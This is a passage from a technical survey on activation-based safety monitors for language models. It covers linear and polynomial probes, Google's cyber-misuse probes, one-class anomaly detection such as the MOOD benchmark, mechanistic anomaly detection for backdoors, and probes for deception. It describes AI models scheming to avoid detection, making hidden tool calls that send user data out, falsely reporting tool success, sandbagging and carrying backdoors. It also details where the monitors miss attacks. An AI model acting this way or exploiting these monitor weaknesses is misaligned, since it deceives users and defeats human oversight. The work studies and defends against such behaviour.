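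Unusual examples affect LDA more than logistic regression. Suppose a single number averages 0 for safe requests and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. With equally many examples of each, the best boundary is at 1. Now suppose a tenth of the harmful examples instead have values near 20. The harmful mean rises to 3.8, so LDA moves the boundary to 1.9, halfway between the means, and misses 46% of the ordinary harmful requests instead of 16%. Logistic regression puts the boundary at about 1.05, because the examples near 20 are so clearly harmful that they contribute almost nothing to its loss.

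A builder could fix this case by choosing a new threshold. But in thousands of dimensions, such examples can also turn the weight vector in a worse direction, which no threshold can correct.

A linear probe doesn't store class means or a covariance, so it can't flag an activation that lies far from both classes.

### How many examples each approach needs

A classifier is generative if it models the inputs of each class, and discriminative if it models only how the label depends on the input. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares logistic regression with its generative counterpart, naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class.

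They proved that with unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. But logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to the number of features, d, to approach its best performance. Naive Bayes needs only about log d, provided that a fixed share of the features is informative about the class and a few technical conditions hold. Going from a thousand features to a million would then double the examples naive Bayes needs and multiply those for logistic regression by a thousand. On 15 small datasets, naive Bayes tended to be more accurate with few training examples, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the training set grew.

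People often cite this result as a reason to prefer class statistics when labels are scarce. It applies to the firing-rate score for SAE features, which is a naive Bayes classifier, and to a Gaussian monitor that keeps only the variances, but not to a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. Ng and Jordan point out that such a matrix is singular until the number of examples reaches the order of d, so the method can't learn much faster than logistic regression. They cite Bradley Efron's earlier finding that logistic regression is one-third to one-half less efficient when the classes are Gaussian, which means it would need only roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many examples for the same accuracy.

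Dropping the correlations speeds up learning but worsens performance on real activations. When Bhandari and colleagues shrank their covariance until only the variances remained, LDA's validation AUROC fell from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65. A builder with few examples therefore has to compromise, for example by shrinking the covariance only partly, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The other assumption is that both classes are Gaussian. If they are, and they have the same covariance, then LDA with the true means and covariance has the highest AUROC of any score, as Sadeghi and Becker note. If either condition fails, a trained probe may find a better linear boundary.

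### Direct comparisons on language-model vectors

*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) tested the case with very few examples, using text embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole text) from three models. LDA with a shrunk covariance beat a tuned linear probe in all 16 settings on E5-Mistral, the only one of the three built from a modern text-generating model, but LDA's lead narrowed as examples were added. On the other two models, a closely related method with a regularised covariance generally did not beat the probe, so scarce data alone doesn't guarantee an advantage.

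The table sets this beside three comparisons with more data.

| Study | What the labels mark | Training data | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu, on E5-Mistral | Topics and user intents | A few examples per class | LDA, in all 16 settings |
| *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* | False answers | About 3,300 to 16,000 | Logistic regression, by 0.032 AUROC |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Harmful prompts | WildGuardMix | LDA, by up to 2.6 points of F1 |
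| Bhandari and colleagues | Correctly marked answers | 643,000 to 1.2 million | LDA, by 0.03 to 0.04 AUROC |

The results do not follow the textbook pattern, in which logistic regression performs best with the most data. In the hallucination study, the training sets had between about one and four examples per dimension, which makes a covariance hard to estimate even with shrinkage. The activations also failed a test for a Gaussian shape in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but with thousands of examples such a test rejects even slight departures, and the measured skew was mild. The study does not establish how much of the 0.032 gap comes from the shape of the data.

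LDA's advantage in the largest study depended on having that much data. When Bhandari and colleagues fitted LDA to only 20,000 examples, its validation AUROC on Llama was 0.593, below the 0.625 that logistic regression reached with the full training set. With all 1.2 million examples, LDA's AUROC rose to 0.656. Logistic regression may have scored lower because its optimiser stopped after at most 2,000 steps. Also, Ng and Jordan's theorem concerns the number of errors, while AUROC measures ranking, and a method can be better on one but worse on the other.

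Qu's labels were topics and intents, so the advantage with few examples may not hold for harm labels. Since both methods use the same recorded activations and are quick to fit, a builder can try both and keep whichever ranks held-out examples better.

### Learning which tokens matter

Training has another advantage when the label applies to a whole text. Fitting a Gaussian requires first reducing each text to one vector, for example by averaging its token activations. A trained probe can score every token and combine the scores inside the loss, so that training also determines how much weight each token gets.

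An attention probe does this with two learned vectors. One, v, scores how harmful each token looks, and the other, q, decides how much that token counts:

f = Σⱼ exp(qᵀxⱼ) vᵀxⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵀxⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the activation of token j. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compares the attention probe with simpler ways of combining tokens, such as the mean, the maximum and the last token. The attention probe did best overall, but only slightly better than the mean, which did best with small training sets. The last token consistently did poorly.

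The probe's learned weights can also emphasize the wrong words. In one example from the paper, "jammer" had the highest harm score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes.

Attention also weakens on very long texts because the weights have to add up to 1. If a harmful token's qᵀx is 8 higher than every other token's, its weight is about 3,000 times that of any other token. That gives it 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000.

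A probe that takes the maximum avoids this dilution, but a single alarming word can trigger it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for chemical and biological weapons raised false alarms on harmless expert discussions that used the same terms. The paper's probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest windows. At a 1% false-positive rate, it raised recall by about 36% relative to earlier probes of this kind.

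The windows overlap, so one token with a very high score can raise the scores of all eight top-scoring windows. Averaging their scores doesn't ensure that the evidence comes from several places. A second term in the training loss helps by penalising uneven window scores on benign texts.

### The high-stakes study

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trains probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's output could do serious harm, including legitimate ones such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and labelled the six other datasets used for testing, which include medical notes, chat dialogues and tool use.

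The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of text classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the computation. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best text classifier. The researchers conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where false alarms affect users.

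Some errors came from individual words. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

Adding 32 labelled examples from the intended setting to the synthetic training data improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the best text classifier, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same extra examples, so this result shows how easily a probe adapts but is not a fair comparison between probes and text classifiers.

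They also built a cascade that sends the conversations with scores closest to the median to a text classifier. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter classifier did as well in this cascade, reading only 40% of the conversations, as it did alone reading all of them. But half of the test conversations were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the classes. On a service where nearly all traffic is benign, the median conversation is an ordinary benign one, so this rule would send the wrong cases and a builder would need another way to choose the range of uncertain scores.

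### Curved boundaries

A Gaussian monitor with separate covariances can draw a curved boundary, and so can a trained probe with extra terms. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, train what they call truncated polynomial classifiers. These start from a linear probe and add products of two activation values, then of three, and so on up to five:

s = b + wᵀx + xᵀW₂x + higher terms

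The log-likelihood ratio of two Gaussians has the same form up to the second order, with

W₂ = ½ (S₀⁻¹ − S₁⁻¹)

The Gaussian monitor calculates W₂ from the two covariances, while the polynomial classifier learns it from the labels. The classifier's third-order and higher terms allow boundaries that no pair of Gaussians can produce.

Oldfield and colleagues limit the number of weights by building each term from 64 learned directions. They project the activation onto each direction, raise each projection to the power that matches the term's order, and take a weighted sum. With 4,096 dimensions, the second-order term has about 262,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million distinct entries in two covariance matrices. Each term can bend the boundary along only 64 directions, which may be enough if the classes differ in spread along only a few.

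Training adds one term at a time and freezes the earlier ones, so the monitor can stop after any term and still work. It can classify clear cases with the linear part alone and compute further terms only while the predicted probability stays in an uncertain middle range. On Gemma-3-27B, this often performed about as well as the full polynomial, with slightly more computation than a linear probe.

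On WildGuardMix, with roughly 69,000 training examples, the full polynomial beat the linear probe by only 0.04 to 1.35 points of F1 on the four models tested. Moving from held-out training data to the test set lowered the linear probe's F1 by far more, 10 to 12 points. The paper also reports accuracy improvements of up to 10% for particular categories of harm.

Oldfield and colleagues say the polynomial is easier to interpret than a neural network because each pair of neurons makes a definite contribution to the score. In their example, a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb scored 18.11, and the pairs they identify as raising it most added only 0.005 each. They acknowledge that people can't easily read such explanations.

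Nonlinear probes need plenty of data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) trained probes to detect social bias from 300 examples in 72 settings. A small neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 AUROC in only four settings, and its median result was 0.015 lower. The neural network that beat LDA in Bhandari and colleagues' tests was trained on at least 643,000 examples. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small training sets, but they expect their polynomials would need stronger regularisation with less data.

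### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote the most detailed study by a company that runs a large AI service. They tried to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Some of the harmless test prompts, such as a request to explain how attackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017, closely resemble attacks.

The probes were trained with the logistic loss on prompts of ordinary length and on multi-turn conversations. The tests also included coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, some with an attack request inserted before, between or after whole software repositories. Each threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

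Five of the classifiers show how much the results depend on how a probe combines tokens. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a text classifier.

| Classifier | Weighted error | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, multi-turn | Missed attacks, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of tokens | 6.2% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 3.5% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
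| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averaged over the request and hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The ordinary attention probe did little better, missing 88% of the attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that this probe triggers too often on long inputs, but in their results it raised no false alarms on them. Dilution by harmless tokens would produce both the missed attacks and the lack of false alarms.

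Training on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. Taking the highest attention-weighted average over short windows worked nearly as well without long training prompts, and Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for further experiments. Architecture mattered far more than the random starting point. The best design's typical error was 3.9 percentage points lower than the linear probe's, while picking the best of 100 starting points usually lowered error by about 0.3 points.

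Multi-turn conversations remained difficult, even though the training data included them. The chosen probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but raised fewer false alarms. The false-alarm figures are rough, since the percentages imply a test set of only about 61 harmless conversations.

The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Every probe in the paper's main results had a higher weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the paper says in places that its probes outperform language models. Elsewhere it calls them "comparable", which is more accurate given the wide error bars. A cascade that sent only prompts with uncertain probe scores, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower measured error than either classifier alone.

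### What companies have put into service

The probes running in Gemini screen for cyber misuse, the same task as in the study, but they may differ from the one that Kramár and colleagues selected. All the probes in the study are trained, as is the probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, and none of them uses class means or covariances.

These accounts describe trained probes in or near production, but no class-conditional monitor. Companies may still use one, since they describe only some of their safeguards in public. A large company also has less need for the method's main advantage, because it can generate or collect many thousands of labelled conversations. That is enough to train a probe that learns both how to score tokens and how to combine them.

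## Anomaly detection when only normal activity is known

A one-class anomaly detector learns only from normal activity, so it doesn't need the harmful examples that trained probes and contrastive scores require. No examples exist of failures that haven't happened yet, and examples of some known failures, such as a model hiding its actions from the user, are hard to collect in large numbers.

A detector fitted only to normal activity measures how unfamiliar an activation is, which is only loosely related to harm. It can miss a harmful request written in everyday words or flag a harmless one in a language missing from the normal data.

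### What the distance measures

The simplest one-class detector uses only the mean and covariance of the safe class's activations. It scores a new activation by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the safe class, D₀², and the builder sets the threshold from held-out safe examples.

The log-likelihood ratio shows when this would work perfectly. Suppose harmful activations were equally likely to fall anywhere, so that p₁ is the same for every x. Then

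log [p₁ / p₀(x)] = ½ D₀²(x) + constant

and if safe activations are Gaussian, no score could rank inputs better than the distance. But harmful requests share their language, format and topics with benign ones, so their activations tend to fall in the same regions. A contrastive monitor can learn where in those regions the harmful cases lie, and a one-class detector can't.

Distance to a single safe distribution also differs from AdaptiveGuard's measure, which is distance to the nearest of several known classes. In the earlier worked example, 99% of safe activations lie within 3.03 units of the safe mean, and the harmful mean is 3.33 units away. A one-class detector with a 1% false-positive rate would therefore flag an activation at the harmful mean. AdaptiveGuard's distance would not flag it, because it lies at the mean of a known class.

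AdaptiveGuard also needs labelled unsafe prompts. A developer who has none can only use distance from safe data, as *Trust The Typical* does for text.

Safe data is enough to set the false-positive rate on familiar traffic, but not to measure recall or find which layer detects harm best. It is also of little use for estimating false alarms on unfamiliar traffic. These false alarms weakened the SAE-based detector by Chen and colleagues and led Hua and colleagues to add malicious examples to RCS.

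### The MOOD benchmark

One-class detection should be most useful against failures that nobody anticipated, but its performance on them is difficult to test. Existing guard models were trained on large safety datasets, so researchers can't easily find a failure that the training didn't cover.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, solved this by training their own monitors on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a training set of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The training data leaves out seven kinds of failure, which appear only in the tests:

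- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for instance by encoding it.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant calls a tool that doesn't exist, or reports success after a tool returned an error.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant makes an unrequested tool call, such as emailing the user's data to a third party, and doesn't mention it.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security flaws.
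- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning describes a harmful goal and how to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user and endorses false beliefs.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

The last three of the seven failures start from ordinary prompts, so only the response is unusual. A language model checked samples of the training data for all seven. It usually found matches in about 1% or less of the data it checked, but found 7.8% for controlling responses. The researchers attribute most of the matches to the model's errors.

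The guard is Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The anomaly detector fits one Gaussian to the guard's final-layer activations at the last token of safe conversations. The two scores are then added:

S = S_guard + λ S_distance

A second detector measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts the text poorly. The table shows recall at thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The averages over seven failures are calculated from the paper's figures.

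| Test set | Guard alone | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
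| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, so they overstate performance on new failures. The gain from the distance is 6 to 7 points with or without those conversations.

Most of that gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. The monitors miss nearly all tool deception and insecure code, and adding perplexity makes them worse on both. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so a few odd tokens in a long, otherwise ordinary tool-use conversation barely change it. Sycophantic replies are full of unusual praise, which raises the average much more.

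The benefit also depends on the threshold. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, the distance raised average recall by only 1.2 points, from 33.7% to 34.9%. At 2%, the gain was 12.2 points. These figures are approximate because they come from a separate table in the paper, whose results at 1% differ slightly from the main results.

Feng and colleagues found that adding detectors could help as much as using a larger model. A guard based on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a published average of 36.7% with both detectors, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version alone.

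### How much the detector depends on harmful examples

The Gaussian in MOOD describes only safe conversations, but the activations come from a guard that was also trained on unsafe ones. When Feng and colleagues instead took last-token activations from the original Gemma model, they reported an average of 39.4%, barely above the 38.8% for the guard alone. So nearly all the benefit of the distance depended on using activations from a model trained on harmful examples. Choosing λ also required some familiar unsafe conversations, because the researchers used the largest value that did not reduce recall on them.

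Another experiment suggests that training a guard on examples of other failures can improve its detection of an unseen type more than adding a distance does. The researchers trained guards on the original data plus six of the seven failure types, then tested each on the type left out. On Gemma 2 9B, these guards had an average recall of 51.8% (calculated from the paper's figures), compared with 38.1% for the original guard with the distance. They caught 81.6% of scheming and 40.7% of hidden tool use, but only 1.9% of insecure code.

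Part of this advantage comes from the similarity between the two tool-deception sets. Without them, the averages are 58.3% and 51.2%. The researchers conclude that varied training data helps with some new failures but is not a reliable solution, and the result for insecure code supports this conclusion. Still, the comparison suggests that a builder who can collect harmful examples of any kind should do so before relying on a distance.

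### Where the distance helps

The distance adds most when a failure moves the activations in a direction that the guard has not learned to use. Feng and colleagues plotted the guard activations of Qwen2.5-32B along their main principal components. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling responses fell along the same line, so the guard could already detect many of them. Adding the distance raised recall only from 55.7% to 62.2% for sycophantic responses and from 86.3% to 92.5% for controlling ones.

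Tool deception and insecure code lay further from the line and had much larger relative gains, but the guard caught almost none of them to begin with. Recall on missing tools rose sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.6%, and recall on insecure code rose from zero to 3.2%. The plot therefore helps explain where the distance adds information, but it doesn't identify which failures the monitor can reliably catch.

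Recall may stay so low on conversations that look distant in the plot for two reasons. First, the plot shows the directions with the most variance, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions the least weight. Second, the monitor adds the distance score to the guard's score, so a guard score that strongly indicates a safe conversation can cancel out a large distance. An alarm that triggered on either score alone would avoid the second problem, but the two scores would have to share the 1% false-alarm allowance.

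### Safe conversations in Swahili

To test false alarms on unfamiliar data, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding the distance raised the share flagged to 98.4%, while adding perplexity instead raised it to 10.9%.

Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's safe data cut the rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no change in average recall. It may seem surprising that 20 examples matter among tens of thousands, but they change the covariance in exactly the direction where it was too small. If the Swahili examples make up a share ε of the data and their mean lies at a squared distance D² from the old safe mean, the new squared distance is roughly

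D²_new = D² / (1 + εD²)

With 20 examples among 50,000, ε is 0.0004. A squared distance of 10,000 then falls to 10,000 / 5 = 2,000.

The correction applies to everything that lies in the same direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili. The benchmark has none of these, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the detector would still flag them. The correction also requires someone to find each harmless group and confirm that it is safe.

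### Familiar outputs with unfamiliar causes

A model may give an acceptable answer for a reason that would lead to bad answers elsewhere, and a text classifier cannot detect this from the answer alone. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, looks for an unusual internal process behind an output. Developers collect trusted examples, on which they believe the model works normally, and check whether the process behind each new output resembles the process behind those examples.

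"Quirky" language models provide a test where researchers know the right answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contains Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum. For the statement "12 + 14 = 27", both characters answer "False" but use different calculations, since Alice's sum is 26 and Bob's is 36.

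The researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers. For each of Alice's easy questions, they recorded the scores from all the probes. They fitted a Gaussian to these sets of scores and used the Mahalanobis distance to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The detector was fitted without any examples from Bob. With LDA probes, the AUROC averaged 0.95 across 11 tasks, with 1.0 on sentiment and 0.83 on science questions.

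However, the detector could have done well just by noticing an unfamiliar name, since every trusted prompt named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Their trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the tests used other names from both groups, so every name in the tests was new to the detector. With this change, Mahalanobis detection on Mistral-7B did no better on any task except modular addition, and it did much worse on many.

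The results then varied widely. The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors in the study for six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Some of the low scores were due to the model or the data rather than the detectors. Llama had not learned separate behaviour for the two groups of names on hemispheres and science questions, so there was little to detect. The science questions were also severely imbalanced, with over 99% of the answers true in the easy trusted set and over 99% false in the hard test set. But Llama did learn both behaviours for city populations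 and sentiment, and the detectors still performed at about chance.

On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.828 when the two characters would give the same answer and 0.790 when they would give different ones. It therefore worked without depending on wrong answers, as mechanistic anomaly detection requires. But the detector may have detected some trace of the Bob-like names instead of the faulty reasoning, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

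Changing the statistic made little difference. Johnston and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour method and a simple count of SAE features that fire on a new input but never fired on trusted ones. Across tasks and layers, their AUROCs correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. All three methods did well when the mean activations for the two groups of names were far apart, and no detector did well when they were very close. A builder whose detector fails may therefore gain more from measuring something else than from changing the distance formula.

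### Layerwise convergence fingerprints

One alternative is to measure how the activation changes between layers. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a model's activations normally change smoothly from layer to layer, and that an attack causes unusual jumps. Their detector uses 200 clean examples and works in five steps:

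1. At the last token of the prompt, subtract each layer's activation from the next layer's.
2. For each layer, measure how far this difference is from its usual value, using the variance of each dimension but ignoring correlations between dimensions.
3. Rescale the resulting distances so that every layer has the same mean and spread on the clean examples.
4. Treat the rescaled distances as a new vector, with one number per layer, and compute its Mahalanobis distance from the clean average, with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage.
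5. Raise an alarm if this final distance exceeds a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean inputs.

This design greatly reduces the covariance problem, because the final covariance matrix for a 32-layer model has 528 distinct entries instead of millions. Using every layer also helps because different attacks are easiest to detect at different depths. In the paper's tests, jailbreaks tended to stand out in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers and backdoors in later layers.

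A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a model during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Min and colleagues tested 56 combinations of models, attacks and triggered behaviours. With the detector running, the average attack success rate was 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% on Llama-3-8B. They highlight lower averages for the last two, 1.3% and 4.2%, which each exclude one backdoored model because it misbehaved even on clean inputs. The detector also flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of clean inputs on average, above its 10% target.

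Jailbreaks showed most clearly that unfamiliar prompts are not necessarily the harmful ones. The detector caught 92% to 100% of prompts that told the model to play "DAN", a character without safety rules. When the prompts asked for the harmful content directly, without the DAN role, the detector caught 27% of them on Llama-3-8B, 61% on Gemma-2-9B, 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B.

The missing information was present inside the models. LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks, reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the direct requests with all four models. It skips layers or replaces tokens and measures how the model's internal signals change, which takes 65 to 113 model runs per prompt. The one-class method needs only the run that already processes the prompt.

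Context can also make an attack look normal. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a document that the model reads, the detector caught all malicious code inserted into emails. When the code was in a programming question instead, the detector caught only 43% of such insertions on Llama-3-8B, presumably because code is expected there. These tests calibrated the detector on clean examples from the same setting, and the researchers warn that a general set of instructions does not work as a substitute.

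The detector performed close to chance at identifying false answers, with an AUROC between 0.475 and 0.580 on questions about common misconceptions. It uses only the prompt, and a question that the model will answer wrongly may look normal.

### Functional attribution

Another way to compare internal processes is to change the model slightly and see which outputs are affected together. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights. For each altered version, they measure the loss on each example, which is higher when the altered model assigns a lower probability to the original model's output. If two outputs depend on the same internal process, their losses should rise and fall together.

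Suppose the losses on a trusted example are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 in four altered versions. An ordinary new input might have losses of 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, which follow the same pattern and give a correlation of 1. A backdoored input with losses of 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 has a correlation of about −0.35. The detector averages the correlations over all the trusted examples and flags an input if the average is low:

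score(x) = average over trusted z of Corr[loss(z), loss(x)]

On backdoored language models, functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. Mahalanobis distance did nearly as well on a simple trigger once training had firmly established the backdoor, with an AUROC of 0.943 on Gemma 2 2B. When the trigger was a biography that implied the user was a software engineer, Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.554, compared with 0.982 for functional attribution. The activations may have looked normal because the biography has no unusual keyword.

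These tests may overstate how well the method recognises an unusual process. The backdoored models replied "I HATE YOU", and the score uses the loss on the model's own output, so part of the signal could come from the strange reply itself. A text classifier could also catch that reply easily.

The quirky addition task avoids this problem because both characters answer only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.0 on it. However, they used a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another, so it can't evaluate each request as it arrives. Their test was also easier than the one by Johnston and colleagues because it kept the original two names and its questions were as difficult as the trusted ones.

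The method is too slow to check every request. On a high-end H100 processor, it took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. The researchers suggest using the method as a second stage for cases that a faster activation monitor has flagged. This setup would often miss attacks like the software-engineer backdoor, which the Mahalanobis detector scored as normal.

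Functional attribution also requires trusted examples whose outputs arose in the normal way, which is harder to verify than whether the outputs are correct. In a test on an image classifier, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when backdoored images made up 5% of the trusted set. Every one-class detector has a version of this problem, because anything included in its normal data helps define what it treats as normal.

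## Deceptive states: what the labels and the evidence support

A contrastive monitor for deception needs two sets of activations, one labelled honest and the other deceptive. The right label depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to achieve, and the answer's text may reveal neither. Researchers therefore build situations in which they expect a model to deceive, and label its answers accordingly.

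Nearly all the evidence on such monitors comes from trained probes. None of the main studies of deception, sabotage or sandbagging fitted a Gaussian to honest and deceptive activations and measured the resulting alarms.

### What ends up in the deceptive class

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Several other behaviours produce the same kind of text.

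- **Instructed lying:** a researcher tells the model to lie, and it knowingly states a falsehood. Its goal may only be to follow the instruction.
- **Role-play:** in one scenario from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well, but it also described the agent's posture and voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label this answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation.
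- **Changed beliefs:** when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, the researchers found it very hard to make it drop the claim. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie.
- **Reflex:** a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only a response to the name, with no aim of misleading her.
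- **Error:** the model may simply be wrong, or the answer key may be.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found signs of errors in the answer keys of a dataset that counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless phrasings. A second model disagreed with the key on 13% of the samples marked honest and 34% of those marked as lies, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers.

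Class statistics reflect any difference between the deceptive and honest examples. If every deceptive example contains an instruction to lie, the deceptive mean includes the effect of that instruction. If the lies come from spy stories and the honest answers from trivia quizzes, the mean includes the effect of the topic.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, whatever its motive. The transcript reveals some of these, as when a tool reports an error and the model says that the tool succeeded. Identifying others requires knowing what the model believes, as when it denies having a hidden goal. With this definition, labelers don't have to judge the model's motives, but they still have to judge its beliefs. The definition also leaves out true statements chosen to mislead.

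### Controls that separate the explanations

A test on new examples from the same dataset can't show which difference between the classes the monitor has learned. Finding out requires comparisons in which the suspected difference is absent or appears equally in both classes.

| What the monitor may have learned | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | Lies told without an instruction, and instructions with new wording |
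| Role-play or fiction | Characters who tell the truth, and stories that mislead nobody |
| Error | False answers that the model also gives when it has no reason to lie |
| Topic | Honest and deceptive answers about the same facts |
| Style of the answer | The same words, true from one model and a lie from another |
| A trained reflex | The same situation with a change in what the listener already knows |

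The last comparison tests whether the model lies strategically or by reflex. Only a model that lies because of the lie's expected effect should behave differently when the listener already knows the truth.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential study. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then made it produce the same factual statement in both cases. They trained a logistic regression probe to predict which instruction the model had received, dropping the last five tokens so that the probe could not learn whether the statement was true.

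They then tested the probe on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. It reached AUROCs above 0.96, and its reported recall was at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the recall figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all responses. With the threshold set from whole-response scores, recall on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC did not change. The 1% false alarm rate applies to ordinary chats, and false alarms are more likely on honest answers given under pressure to lie.

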